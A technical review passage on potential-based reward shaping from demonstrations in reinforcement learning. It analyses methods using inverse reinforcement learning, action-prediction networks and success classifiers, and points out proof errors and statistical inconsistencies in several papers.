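Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage over the best rivals, and suggest that six price and volume features may not contain much more to find. They claim their method is clearly better than AlphaGen, which uses the same learning algorithm, but in three of the four columns the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of their method across its five runs. They left the distance-based shaping methods out of the test on later data, so the only evidence that matching beats distance comes from the training period.

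## Potentials from inverse reinforcement learning, and an error in their proof

A similarity potential favours individual recorded actions, including mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to estimate the demonstrator's goal by searching for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be good. That function also scores states the demonstrator never visited.

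In 2016 Suay and colleagues turned a reward recovered by inverse reinforcement learning into a potential in two ways. Their static method uses the recovered reward itself as Φ. Their dynamic method learns a second value function from the recovered reward during training and uses that as Φ. The dynamic method learned much faster than competing methods in Super Mario, but the proof of its policy invariance contains an error.

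### Fitting a reward to the recordings

Suay and colleagues used an algorithm from Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which works without knowing the transition probabilities of the task. The designer first chooses features, numbers f₁, f₂ and so on that describe a state, such as a position or whether an enemy is near. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

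R_IRL(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

To find the weights, the algorithm adds up each feature over every recorded run and averages these totals over the demonstrations. It then looks for a probability distribution P over runs whose average totals match, within a small tolerance. Many distributions do, so it picks the one closest to B, the distribution of runs under some baseline policy. The measure of closeness is relative entropy, the sum of P ln(P/B) over all runs. If n₁(τ) is the total of the first feature in run τ, the solution has the form

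P(τ) ∝ B(τ) exp[w₁n₁(τ) + w₂n₂(τ) + …]

A run with a higher total reward is therefore exponentially more likely. The algorithm raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than P predicts, and lowers it when they contain less. It estimates the feature averages under P from sample runs, and the unknown transition probabilities cancel out of the estimate.

Suppose the only feature counts the steps a run spends near the goal. Half of the baseline runs spend 2 steps there and half spend 10, while the demonstrations average 8. To match this average, P must put three quarters of its weight on the runs with 10 steps, so exp(10w)/exp(2w) = 3. This gives w = (ln 3)/8 ≈ 0.14, so states near the goal get a positive reward.

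Averaging makes the result fairly insensitive to an occasional bad run. If nine of ten demonstrations spend 8 steps near the goal and one spends 2, the average is 7.4 and w falls to about 0.09, so the recovered reward still draws the agent toward the goal. This may be why the IRL potential withstood bad demonstrations better than the Gaussian one in the 2015 comparison by Suay and colleagues, which also covered Mountain Car and Puddle World. Averaging doesn't help against an error that every demonstration shares. If all ten runs spend only 4 steps near the goal, w becomes −0.14, and the recovered reward pushes the agent away from the goal.

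The choice of features matters a lot. Boularias and colleagues recovered a nearly correct reward for a simulated car race from ten demonstrations, but their three features were reaching the finish line, leaving the track and a constant. The true reward was a bonus for reaching the finish line and a penalty for leaving the track, so the algorithm only had to find the sizes of the two. They also point out that the problem has no unique answer, because many rewards, including every constant one, can make the same policy optimal.

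The algorithm requires runs of equal length, so in the 2016 paper Suay and colleagues repeated the last observation of the shorter runs in their maze task and cut the longer runs in Mario, which removed the ends of nine of the ten Mario recordings. They also describe B as the distribution of the expert's runs. Taken literally, this would make the method useless, because P could equal B, the totals would already match, and every weight would be zero. Suay's doctoral dissertation (2016) repeats this description. But the shaped agents behaved differently from unshaped ones, so the code presumably followed the original algorithm.

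### Using a reward as if it were a value

The static method sets Φ(s) = R_IRL(s) and adds the usual shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This potential depends only on the state and stays fixed, so the invariance theorem applies without an action correction, as long as Φ is set to zero when an episode ends. The paper does not mention that condition. In the maze, where γ = 1 and there is one goal region, omitting it would give nearly the same bonus to every successful run. The omission could matter more in Mario, where γ = 0.9 and a run can end at the finish, in death or at a time limit.

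The static method's weakness is that its potential, the recovered reward, measures how good a state is now, while the ideal potential, V*, measures how much reward lies ahead. The difference is largest when IRL recovers the true reward exactly. In the two-route world, the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else. Used as a potential, it would be zero in every state where the agent still has steps to take, and the designer has to set it to zero at the goal as well, so the agent would get no shaping reward. The static method can help only because the recovered reward is denser than the true one.

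A dense reward built from simple features can also misrepresent future returns. Suay and colleagues recorded only the agent's horizontal and vertical position in the maze. If the reward used just those two numbers, the potential was a tilted plane, the same whatever the walls. Suppose a state just behind a wall is close to the goal in a straight line but 20 steps away by the open path. With γ = 0.9, its true value is 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14. A state halfway along the detour, 10 steps from the goal, has a value of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. A plane that rises towards the goal can rank these two states the other way round. The shaping would then reward the agent for walking up to the wall and penalise it for starting on the detour.

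### Learning a potential during training

The dynamic method sums the recovered reward over future steps to get a value. It uses dynamic potential-based advice, a technique from *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015).

Without the action correction, an action potential penalises the very action the expert wanted to encourage. It would be easier for the expert to name the extra reward directly, as a function R†(s,a), and let a program find a potential that produces it. Such a potential must satisfy

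γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a)

which rearranges to

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′)

This is the ordinary equation for a value function, with −R† as the reward. The agent can therefore learn Φ from experience alongside its Q-values, by making this update after each step:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β [ −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ]

Here β is a learning rate and a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Learning from the next action taken, instead of from the best one available, is the difference between this rule, known as SARSA, and Q-learning. The shaping reward uses the updated potential on arrival and the earlier one on departure:

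F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′,a′) − Φₜ(s,a)

Suay and colleagues replace R† with the recovered reward R_IRL. R_IRL depends only on the state, but the learned Φ also depends on the action, because different actions lead to different futures.

The potential now changes while the agent learns, which the original invariance theorem did not allow for. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) had extended the theorem to changing potentials over states. If each state's potential is taken at the time the agent is in that state, the term added on arrival still cancels the term subtracted on departure. To show how little the potential affects the final policy, Devlin and Kudenko gave a maze agent a new random potential between 0 and 50 for each state it entered. In a second test, the random potentials favoured moving away from the goal. Both agents learned the optimal 41-step route, over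 1,000 episodes and 100 repetitions, though more slowly than an unshaped agent.

Harutyunyan and colleagues combined this result with action potentials and concluded that their method needs no action correction if Φ starts at zero. Suay and colleagues adopted this conclusion. They write that the agent will ultimately learn the task even with suboptimal demonstrations, because shaping guarantees it.

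### The maze

The first test was a maze with continuous positions, in which the agent moves 0.02 of the maze's width at a time. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for hitting a wall or boundary, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. Suay, who had built the maze, recorded ten deliberately imperfect runs, which averaged about 338 steps and a score of −327.5. Five agents then trained in 25 trials each, with 150 episodes per trial and at most 6,000 steps per episode. "HAT" and "similarity" are the two earlier methods, which start the agent with a preference for demonstrated actions.

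| Agent | First episode | Last episode | Total reward | Episodes to pass the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped SARSA | −3,730 | −223 | −152,000 | 110 |
| Static IRL | −7,973 | −166 | −94,000 | 90 |
| Dynamic IRL | −3,494 | −268 | −114,000 | 115 |
| HAT | −165 | −222 | −150,000 | 135 |
| Similarity | −324 | −186 | −160,000 | 136 |

The static method had the lowest first score, −7,973, but then learned fastest. Wandering alone can't explain that score, because 6,000 steps lose only 6,000 points. The agent must also have hit walls some 200 times or more, as it would if the potential pointed through them. It then learned to go around the walls, and its total reward was significantly higher than that of every other agent.

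The dynamic method also collected significantly more total reward than the unshaped agent and the two earlier methods. But it took slightly longer than the unshaped agent to pass the human, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that it learned faster in both tasks. By the last episode, no two agents differed significantly.

HAT's score in its first episode was about as good as the best final score. Its performance then fell for a while, because the agent loses a point at every step and each action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried. The same thing happened to the similarity agent. A good start helped little here, since both agents had to explore the maze anyway.

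### Super Mario

The Mario test was much larger than the one from 2015. The agent observed 27 variables, including nearby enemies and obstacles, and played a new randomly generated level in each episode. It earned 1,024 points for finishing and lost 512 for dying. The human's ten recorded runs averaged 1,224 points. Each agent trained for 20,000 episodes, in ten trials.

| Agent | First score | Final score | Total reward (millions) | Episodes to pass the human |
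|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped Q(λ)-learning | −425 | 1,410 | 20.1 | 11,000 |
| Static IRL | −44 | 1,432 | 22.3 | 10,000 |
| Dynamic IRL | −391 | 1,399 | 25.7 | 4,000 |
| HAT | −457 | 867 | 13.3 | never |
| Similarity | 130 | 1,268 | 22.3 | 12,000 |

The dynamic method clearly learned fastest. It passed the human after 4,000 episodes and reached its final level after about 8,000, before any other agent had caught up with the human. The difference in total reward between it and each other agent is highly significant. The gain was only in speed, since the unshaped agent ended up at about the same level.

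The similarity agent started best but ended at 1,268, near the human's score and below the unshaped agent's. Suay and colleagues explain that the agent earns reward for acting like the demonstrator, and that many demonstrations can contradict one another. They add that it is guaranteed to reach the unshaped agent's level eventually, but it had not done so after 20,000 episodes.

The paper's text is inconsistent with its table of p-values for the final scores. According to the text, the unshaped, static and dynamic agents all finished significantly better than both HAT and the similarity agent. Of these six comparisons, only static against similarity (0.04) and dynamic against similarity (below 0.001) have a p-value below 0.05 in the table. The p-value for unshaped against similarity is 0.06. The p-values for HAT are stranger, because HAT trails the unshaped agent by 543 points with a p-value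 of 0.72, but trails the similarity agent by only 401 points with a p-value of 0.02. At least one of these numbers may be a mistake.

According to the text, the static agent also collected significantly more total reward than every agent except the dynamic one, but its total was practically identical to the similarity agent's (p = 0.98). The results are therefore evidence of the dynamic method's speed in Mario, but they do not show that either IRL method leads to a better final policy.

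Suay and colleagues also trained the dynamic agent on shorter recordings, using 100, 500 or 953 observations from each of the ten runs. Longer recordings led to faster learning but had no significant effect on the final score. They left varying the quality of the demonstrations for future work, so the claim that bad demonstrations do no lasting harm depended on the proof.

### The error

Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in 2020. It concerns the term that remains after the shaping rewards cancel. Harutyunyan and colleagues added up the shaping rewards from the start of training, at time 0:

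[γΦ₁(s₁,a₁) − Φ₀(s₀,a₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂,a₂) − Φ₁(s₁,a₁)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ₀(s₀,a₀). They concluded that the shaped value of any action is its true value minus its initial potential. If all potentials start at zero, no correction is needed, and the agent can pick the action with the highest Q-value.

That calculation is right for the first action the agent ever takes. But the agent also has to choose at time 500 and at time 50,000. For a choice at time t, the sum of future shaping rewards begins at t:

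[γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ,aₜ)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂,aₜ₊₂) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁)] + …

Now −Φₜ(sₜ,aₜ) remains, so

Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φₜ(s,a)

The agent must therefore add back the current potential Φₜ, and by then Φₜ is no longer zero.

In the two-route world, for example, suppose bad advice gives a reward of 1 for choosing the long route at S and 0 everywhere else. The learned potential settles at −1 for the long route and 0 for the short one.

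| Value at S | Short route | Long route | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.81 | 0.59 | short |
| Shaped value, adding Φ₀ = 0 | 0.81 | 1.59 | long |
| Shaped value, adding Φₜ | 0.81 | 0.59 | short |

Without the right correction, the long route has value 0.59 + 1, as if the designer had added the advice to the reward as a plain bonus. The 2015 paper hints at this problem when it proves that once Φ has settled, the average shaping reward equals R†, whatever R† is. An arbitrary reward can change the optimal policy, so a method that can deliver any reward the expert chooses cannot also guarantee that the best action stays the same.

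Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for state potentials still holds because the remaining term, −Φ(s,t), is the same for every action available in s, even though it changes over time. The problem arises only when a potential both changes over time and depends on the action.

A changing potential over states must still meet certain conditions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns about potentials calculated from the agent's value estimates or policy. The shaping reward then depends on what the agent has learned so far as well as on the state, so the original theorem, which is about a fixed task, does not simply carry over. Many modern agents also store old steps and learn from them repeatedly. If a program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both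 with the current potential restores the standard form, but the agent then faces a slightly different shaped task after each update.

### Why the original experiments missed it

Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid, with advice that rewarded the agent for moving right or down, towards the goal. When they gave this reward as a plain bonus, the agent learned to collect it repeatedly instead of heading for the goal. With dynamic advice, it learned to reach the goal faster than an unshaped agent. The two kinds of reward are equal on average once Φ has settled, so this difference probably arose while Φ was still changing, and not from the protection that potentials should give. The test lasted only 100 episodes.

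They also used Cart Pole, where the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole leans. The agents could balance the pole for up to 10,000 steps. With the best discount factor for each method, the dynamic agent averaged 9,982 steps in the last tenth of training, compared with 5,115 for the unshaped agent and 9,511 for an agent that received the advice as a plain bonus.

The same experiment included an agent that used the advice reward directly as an action potential. It averaged 8,618 steps with γ = 0.99 but only 80 with γ = 0.8. This drop is a reason not to treat a reward as a value, though it probably has another cause as well. The paper describes no action correction for this agent, so each recommended push lost 0.1 in shaped value. With γ = 0.8, a fall many steps away hardly affects the Q-values, and a difference of 0.1 can decide the action. The static IRL method needs no such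 correction, because its potential depends only on the state.

These tests used only good advice, which tends to leave the best policy unchanged when added to the task reward, so the tests did not reveal the flaw. Behboudian and colleagues repeated both tasks, with a slightly different Cart Pole, and confirmed that the method speeds up learning when the advice is good, before testing it with bad advice.

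### Bad advice on four squares

Behboudian and colleagues ran their test on a 2×2 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.3. An "expert" gave the agent a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Episodes lasted up to 100 steps, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

The agent with dynamic advice never settled on the optimal policy, even when its initial share of random actions was raised from 10% to 30% and 50% to increase exploration. The agent that added back the current potential did find the optimal policy, as the corrected formula predicts.

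Once the shaping reward has come to equal the advice, the uncorrected agent earns more reward by avoiding the goal than by entering it. When it is next to the goal, it can collect 1 by entering. If it steps away and back forever instead, it collects 1 from the expert on every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10. This is the same failure as the circling bicycle, which the method was designed to prevent.

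### The correction removes the help

Adding back Φₜ restores the guarantee but can slow learning. When Behboudian and colleagues reversed the advice so that it rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

The reason is that Q lags behind Φ. Suppose the expert rewards an action with 1 in a state where the task reward and all later potentials are zero. Q and Φ start at zero, with learning rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the ones that worked best for the corrected agent in this test. When the agent first tries the action, the shaping reward is −Φ = 0, so Q stays at 0, but the update from the negated advice lowers Φ to −0.1. The agent now ranks the action by Q + Φ = −0.1, below an action it has never tried.

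| Times tried | Shaping reward received | Q | Φ | Q + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.27 | −0.22 |

At first, the recommended action looks worse the more often the agent tries it, because each update to Q uses an earlier potential while the correction uses the latest and most negative one. After many more tries, Q approaches 1 and Φ approaches −1, so their sum returns to zero and the advice has no effect. With a fixed potential, the correction would instead make the agent prefer recommended actions from the start.

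### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues proposed an alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), that leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only. It learns Φ separately from the negated advice, as before, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

Because Φ is negative for recommended behaviour, subtracting it favours that behaviour. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent chooses by its Q-values alone, and the advice can no longer change which policy is optimal. The guidance fades out as in HAT's policy reuse, but Φ reflects the advice the agent can expect later as well as the advice for the current action.

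On the four squares, PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad expert and learned a little faster with the good one. On the 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole, PIES with good advice learned faster than both the unshaped agent and the corrected version of dynamic advice.

The test with bad advice was easier than it sounds, because Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the quality of the advice. On the four squares, they tried values from 5 to 50 and used the best for each expert, which was 5 episodes for the bad one and 50 for the good one. A designer with a set of demonstrations may not know which kind they are. With a large C, the agent would still recover from bad advice, but only after many misleading episodes, while a small C would discard good advice early. The guarantee covers only the policy the agent learns in the end, so how much a wrong C matters depends on how long the designer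 can train the agent.

### What this means for the dynamic IRL method

Suay and colleagues describe the same shaping reward as Harutyunyan and colleagues and do not mention an action correction, so the error applies directly to their dynamic method. Once the potential has settled, the agent maximises the task reward plus the recovered reward. If IRL turned a bad habit of the demonstrator's into a reward, the agent can keep that habit however long it trains.

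The recovered reward can do harm even when it describes the demonstrator well. Relative-entropy IRL compares runs of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward of every state raises the total of every run by the same amount, and the fit doesn't determine the constant. The constant cancels with the rest of the potential in the static method, but in the dynamic method it rewards every extra step. Suay and colleagues multiplied the shaping rewards in the maze by 100, so an average recovered reward of 0.01 per step would cancel the penalty for moving. Anything higher would reward the agent for staying out of the goal.

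The maze agents reached the goal, and the Mario agent finished within 11 points of the unshaped one, so neither experiment shows lasting damage. Both used a demonstrator who was trying to do the task well, and the reward recovered from such a demonstrator mostly agrees with the task reward. The Mario agent did learn fast, but this may be the effect of a plain bonus that happened to suit the task.

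Correcting the dynamic method with Φₜ would probably make it lose that speed. PIES could use the recovered reward as its advice, but Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES only with handwritten advice. The static method keeps its guarantee if the designer sets the final potential to zero. In Mario, however, it passed the human only about 1,000 episodes before the unshaped agent did, compared with 7,000 for the dynamic method.

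## A neural network trained to predict the expert's action

The similarity and inverse reinforcement learning methods both need a designer to choose the numbers that describe a state, such as a position or the distance to an enemy. An agent that sees only images isn't given these numbers. In *Deep Reward Shaping from Demonstrations* (2017), Hussein, Elyan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on raw pixels. The network learns to predict the demonstrator's action, as HAT's decision tree does, but its output is used as a potential over states.

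### From predicted actions to a potential

The network takes an image of 84 by 84 pixels and has one output per action. For each demonstrated image, the training target is 1 for the action the demonstrator took and 0 for the others, a format known as one-hot. If P(s,a) is the trained network's output for action a, the potential of a state is the highest output:

Φ(s) = max P(s,a)

The shaping reward is the usual γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Since the maximum is over all actions and the network stays fixed during reinforcement learning, Φ is an ordinary state potential and needs no action correction.

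However, taking the maximum discards which action the network predicted. Outputs of (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0, 0.9) give the same potential, although they predict different actions. If the agent takes the wrong action in a demonstrated state, it loses reward only when the action leads to a state with a lower potential.

The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It stores its steps, draws random batches from them, and trains the network to move Q(s,a) towards the target

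y = r + γ max Q′(s′,a′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Q′ is an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes periodically so that the targets don't shift with every update.

Networks that choose between categories usually end in a softmax, which turns the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. Hussein and colleagues instead use a linear output to avoid sharp potential estimates for unseen states. A softmax depends only on the differences between outputs, so it can give an action a high value even for an image unlike any in the demonstrations. For example, it turns raw outputs of (3, 0, 0, 0) into a top value of 0.87. With four actions, the top value is always at least 0.25.

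A linear output can fall to 0.1 or lower on a strange image, but nothing in the training makes it do so. Every demonstrated image has one target of 1, so the training data has no example of a state that should have a low potential. Hussein and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two kinds of output.

### Familiarity with the path

On the demonstrated images, a well-trained network has a top output near 1. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the potential is 1 on the expert's path and 0.3 beside it:

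| Move | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward along the path | 1 | 1 | −0.01 |
| Backward along the path | 1 | 1 | −0.01 |
| Off the path | 1 | 0.3 | −0.70 |
| Back onto the path | 0.3 | 1 | +0.69 |

This potential measures how familiar a state is rather than how close it is to the goal, so the agent learns whether it is on the expert's path but not which way to go. The ideal potential, V*, would rise from 0.57 to 1 along a 57-step path to a goal worth 1. On an open grid, the familiarity potential also penalises good moves, because many routes are equally short and the expert showed only one.

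A potential that is flat along the expert's path can still help an agent whose Q-values start near zero. Each step along the path slightly lowers the Q-value of the action taken, so untried actions rank above tried ones. Stepping off the path lowers the value far more, so continuing along the path soon has the highest Q-value. This follows from Müller and Kudenko's analysis of initial values, although it holds exactly only when the Q-values are stored in a table.

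The potential is least reliable in the states an agent mostly visits early in training. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to reward models trained on successful demonstrations, because such models are defined only around the demonstrated states and an agent at that stage may be far from them.

### The missing last step

Hussein and colleagues cite the invariance theorem, but their pseudo-code drops the shaping reward on the last step. If a step ends in a terminal state, the target is just y = r. In an episode of T steps that ends in s_T, the remaining shaping rewards add up to

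γ^(T−1)Φ(s_(T−1)) − Φ(s₀)

The missing reward would have added γ^(T−1)[0 − Φ(s_(T−1))], cancelling the first term. Without it, the agent's return still includes the discounted potential of the last state before the end. Grześ found this fault in his own earlier proposal to set the final shaping reward to zero.

The reward for reaching the goal has the same discount, γ^(T−1), so the leftover term in effect raises that reward from 1 to 1 + Φ(s_(T−1)). In the two-route world, suppose the demonstrator took the long route, so the last state before the goal has a potential of 1 on that route and 0 on the short one. If we leave out Φ(S), which is the same for both, the long route is now worth 0.59 × 2 = 1.18 and the short one is still worth 0.81, so the agent would copy the demonstrator's detour no matter how long it trained.

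The error did little harm in the experiments, because the demonstrator took a shortest route and the task could end only at the target. The last cell of that route had a potential near 1. The leftover term mostly breaks ties, favouring this route over equally short ones that enter the target from a less familiar cell. This violates strict invariance, but the favoured route is still optimal. With γ = 0.99, a route two steps longer could be preferred only if its last cell had a potential above about 1.04. A linear output can exceed that value, but the agent would still reach the target, and the experiments measured only whether it did.

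Dropping the last step may even have helped. With the correct formula, the step into the target would earn 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the reward would not distinguish the first success from an ordinary step. Multiplying the potential by 0.5 would have kept the guarantee and left a reward of 0.5 for that step.

### Three grids and one route

The experiments used grids of 5×5, 15×15 and 30×30 cells. The agent could move in four directions and saw its current cell as a picture of the cell's number. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for trying to leave the grid. On the largest grid, the shortest route took 57 actions.

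The demonstrations were five complete runs of an optimal policy. The policy was deterministic, the start and target were fixed, and the paper describes no randomness in the moves, so the five runs were presumably identical. On the largest grid, the network would then have seen 57 of the 900 cells, about 6%.

Each agent trained for 1,000 epochs and took a test after each one. Its score was the number of tests so far in which it had reached the target. Hussein and colleagues first tried a new rule that updates the older copy of the network whenever the training loss falls to 0.02. Without shaping, this rule did better than updating at fixed intervals of 100, 500, 2,500 or 10,000 steps on every grid. On the largest grid, the agent with the 100-step interval didn't learn at all.

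The shaped agent found a stable solution sooner than plain DQN, both with the new rule and with a fixed interval of 500 steps. Its advantage grew with the size of the grid. When the agents began with 40% random actions instead of 100%, plain DQN did much worse on the 30×30 grid, while the shaped agent still learned quickly. This fits the idea that the potential kept the agent near the demonstrated path, where it needed less random exploration to find the target.

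Hussein and colleagues present these results as learning curves and mention no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of each difference is due to chance. They also leave out an obvious comparison, an agent that always takes the action with the highest P(s,a). With a fixed start and perfect demonstrations, this agent would follow the expert's route to the target without reinforcement learning. The experiments show that the potential speeds up DQN, but on a task where copying the expert would probably have been enough.

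Several features of the task also limit what it can show about harder ones:

- The demonstrator made no mistakes. A detour in the recordings would have had a potential near 1 as well.
- The target never moved, and the images didn't show where it was. After a move, the potential would still lead the agent along the old route.
- Each image identified its cell exactly, but similar images didn't mean nearby cells. If the cells are numbered row by row, 108 and 708 look alike but are 20 rows apart, while the neighbours 99 and 100 look quite different.

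With camera images, nearby positions usually look similar, so the network might generalise better. Hussein and colleagues planned to try a more realistic simulator next.

### Learning from success and failure

Language models are now also commonly trained to predict a demonstrator's next action, where the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Li, Vu and colleagues prove in *Beyond Imitation* (2025) that this training is a special case of a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the trained model contains an implicit reward for each token. Unlike Hussein's potential, this reward scores the action itself. Further reinforcement learning with it improved the models' results on instruction-following tests.

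Recent methods in robotics more often train a classifier on two sets of recordings, which provides the bad examples that Hussein's network lacked. The classifier can learn to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, as adversarial discriminators do, but that difference shrinks as the learner improves. *DrS* (2024) proposed distinguishing successful runs from failed ones instead, because those remain different.

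The best-documented recent example with demonstrations is DEMO3, which López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues (2025) present in *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning*. It assumes that a task has stages, such as grasping a peg, lining it up and inserting it, and that the environment reports the current stage as a number r. For each stage, a classifier learns from the demonstrations and the agent's own runs whether a state was followed by a later stage. The reward at each step is

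r + β tanh(δ(s))

where δ is the output of the current stage's classifier, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and β is at most 1/3. A state in stage 2 therefore earns at least 1.67 and a state in stage 1 at most 1.33.

DEMO3 also uses the demonstrations to pretrain a policy by behavioural cloning and to help train a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions so that the agent can plan. López Escoriza and colleagues tested it on 16 simulated tasks with camera images, using 5 to 100 demonstrations per task and five random seeds. They compared it with behavioural cloning alone and three other methods: MoDem, which uses demonstrations and a world model but no learned reward; LaNE, which rewards the agent for staying near the demonstrations; and TD-MPC2, the planner DEMO3 builds on, without demonstrations. The table gives final success rates in percent.

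| Tasks | DEMO3 | MoDem | LaNE | TD-MPC2 | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, 5 tabletop tasks | 76.4 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Meta-World, 5 tasks | 78.0 | 71.4 | 7.7 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| ManiSkill, 2 humanoid tasks | 92.0 | 41.7 | 3.5 | 16.7 | 24.0 |
| Robosuite, 4 tasks | 87.5 | 25.3 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 31.0 |

The learned reward accounts for only part of the method's improvement over TD-MPC2. When López Escoriza and colleagues removed it on the ManiSkill tabletop tasks, pretraining and frequent reuse of the demonstrations still gave a large improvement. The learned reward mattered most on long tasks and with few demonstrations. With five demonstrations of stacking cubes or inserting a peg, only the full method had any real success.

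The comparison probably favours DEMO3 somewhat, because the number of demonstrations for each task was chosen so that the best method could solve it. The demonstrations also came from an agent trained with a dense reward and exact state information, which a designer with only a sparse reward would not have. The experiments included no real robots or human demonstrators.

This kind of classifier is much closer to the ideal potential than Hussein's network is, because the chance of reaching the next stage measures future success. But DEMO3 gives the agent the score itself at every step rather than the change in the score, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply. The limit on β prevents the agent from gaining by staying in an early stage when it could move to a later one and remain there, but the agent could still prefer a slower route.

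Suppose one route spends 10 steps in stage 1 and another spends 11. Without discounting, the task reward over the first 11 steps is 12 for the fast route and 11 for the slow one. If the classifier gives its lowest score along the fast route and its highest along the slow one, the total becomes at most 9.0 for the fast route and about 14.7 for the slow one. The same classifier could serve as a potential over states, but the paper doesn't test that.

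Training the reward and the policy together is also difficult because the policy has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration and Stable Planning for Sparse-Reward Manipulation from Limited Demonstrations* presents QUEST, a method to reduce this problem. With 10 demonstrations per task, QUEST outperformed earlier methods by 17% on average over 16 simulated tasks, and its policies worked on five real-robot tasks without further training. Other robot systems avoid graded scores. *PAKT* (2026), for example, gives a reward of 1 when a success classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, which leaves the reward sparse.

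### A guarantee without a potential

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, offer a different guarantee for a reward that is not a difference of potentials. Their classifier estimates the probability f that a state and action came from a successful episode, and the agent receives

r + λ log[f/(1 − f)]

with the logarithm cut off at a fixed limit in both directions. With λ = 0.05, an f of 0.8 adds about 0.07 and an f of 0.2 subtracts the same amount.

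They prove that in a deterministic world, any policy that is optimal for this reward also maximises the chance of success. No episode has ever succeeded from a dead end, so every further step there earns the lowest possible score. A successful route earns at least that much per step, plus 1 for the success, so an optimal policy never enters a dead end it could have avoided. The proof doesn't hold when transitions are random, because an action that once led to success may usually lead to failure. It also relies on exact counts of past visits, while the experiments use a neural network. Nor does it show that the agent will finish quickly.

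The method improved robot policies that already succeeded some of the time. On four simulated tasks, π0, a robot control model with 3.3 billion parameters, started with success rates of 10% to 30%. With the method, it reached 90% in roughly half as many steps as with the success reward alone. On a real robot arm, the method achieved success rates over 80% on three tasks, including two where training on the success reward alone failed.

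The method had less of an advantage when Tsao and colleagues trained agents from scratch with 200 demonstrations. The agents learned much better than with the success reward alone, but only about as well as with GAIL, an imitation method that separates expert from learner and ignores the task reward. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers saw almost the same examples, because a new agent fails every time. Separating success from failure may therefore add little to demonstrations until the agent starts to succeed.

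A classifier can also distinguish the expert from the learner without giving a useful reward. In *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies from a teacher's recorded runs, a discriminator reached an accuracy of about 0.78, but the robot's success rate stayed near its starting level, at 26.2%. A run with random noise as the reward briefly reached 42% during training, so a temporary peak is poor evidence that a learned reward works.

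*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) examined what such a discriminator had learned in a robot version of the tabletop game Klask. Its score fell steadily as the player's peg got farther from the ball, with a rank correlation of −1.0. Staying near the ball is typical of an expert but doesn't win the game, and the trained agent played poorly. The paper suggests using the discriminator to find terms for a handwritten shaping reward, since the expert's reward had included the distance to the ball.

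## Density models and discriminators on a robot arm

Hussein's network had no training examples of states that should have a low potential. A probability density doesn't need them because its total over all states and actions must equal 1, so a model that puts more density on the demonstrations has less to put elsewhere. In *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020) used this property to shape rewards for robot arms. They trained generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, on demonstrated pairs of state and action. One of their potentials comes from a normalizing flow, which computes a density, and the other comes from the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN).

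The method needs no recorded rewards and includes the action correction. Wu's (2020) bachelor's thesis, *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning through Reward Shaping for Continuous Control*, describes the same method with further experiments, including one in which the potential did bias the final policy.

### Fitting a density to the demonstrations

A normalizing flow is an invertible function that turns data into draws from a simple distribution, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. If x is a demonstrated pair (s,a) and z is the point to which the function sends it, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of x:

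log p(x) = log p₀(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

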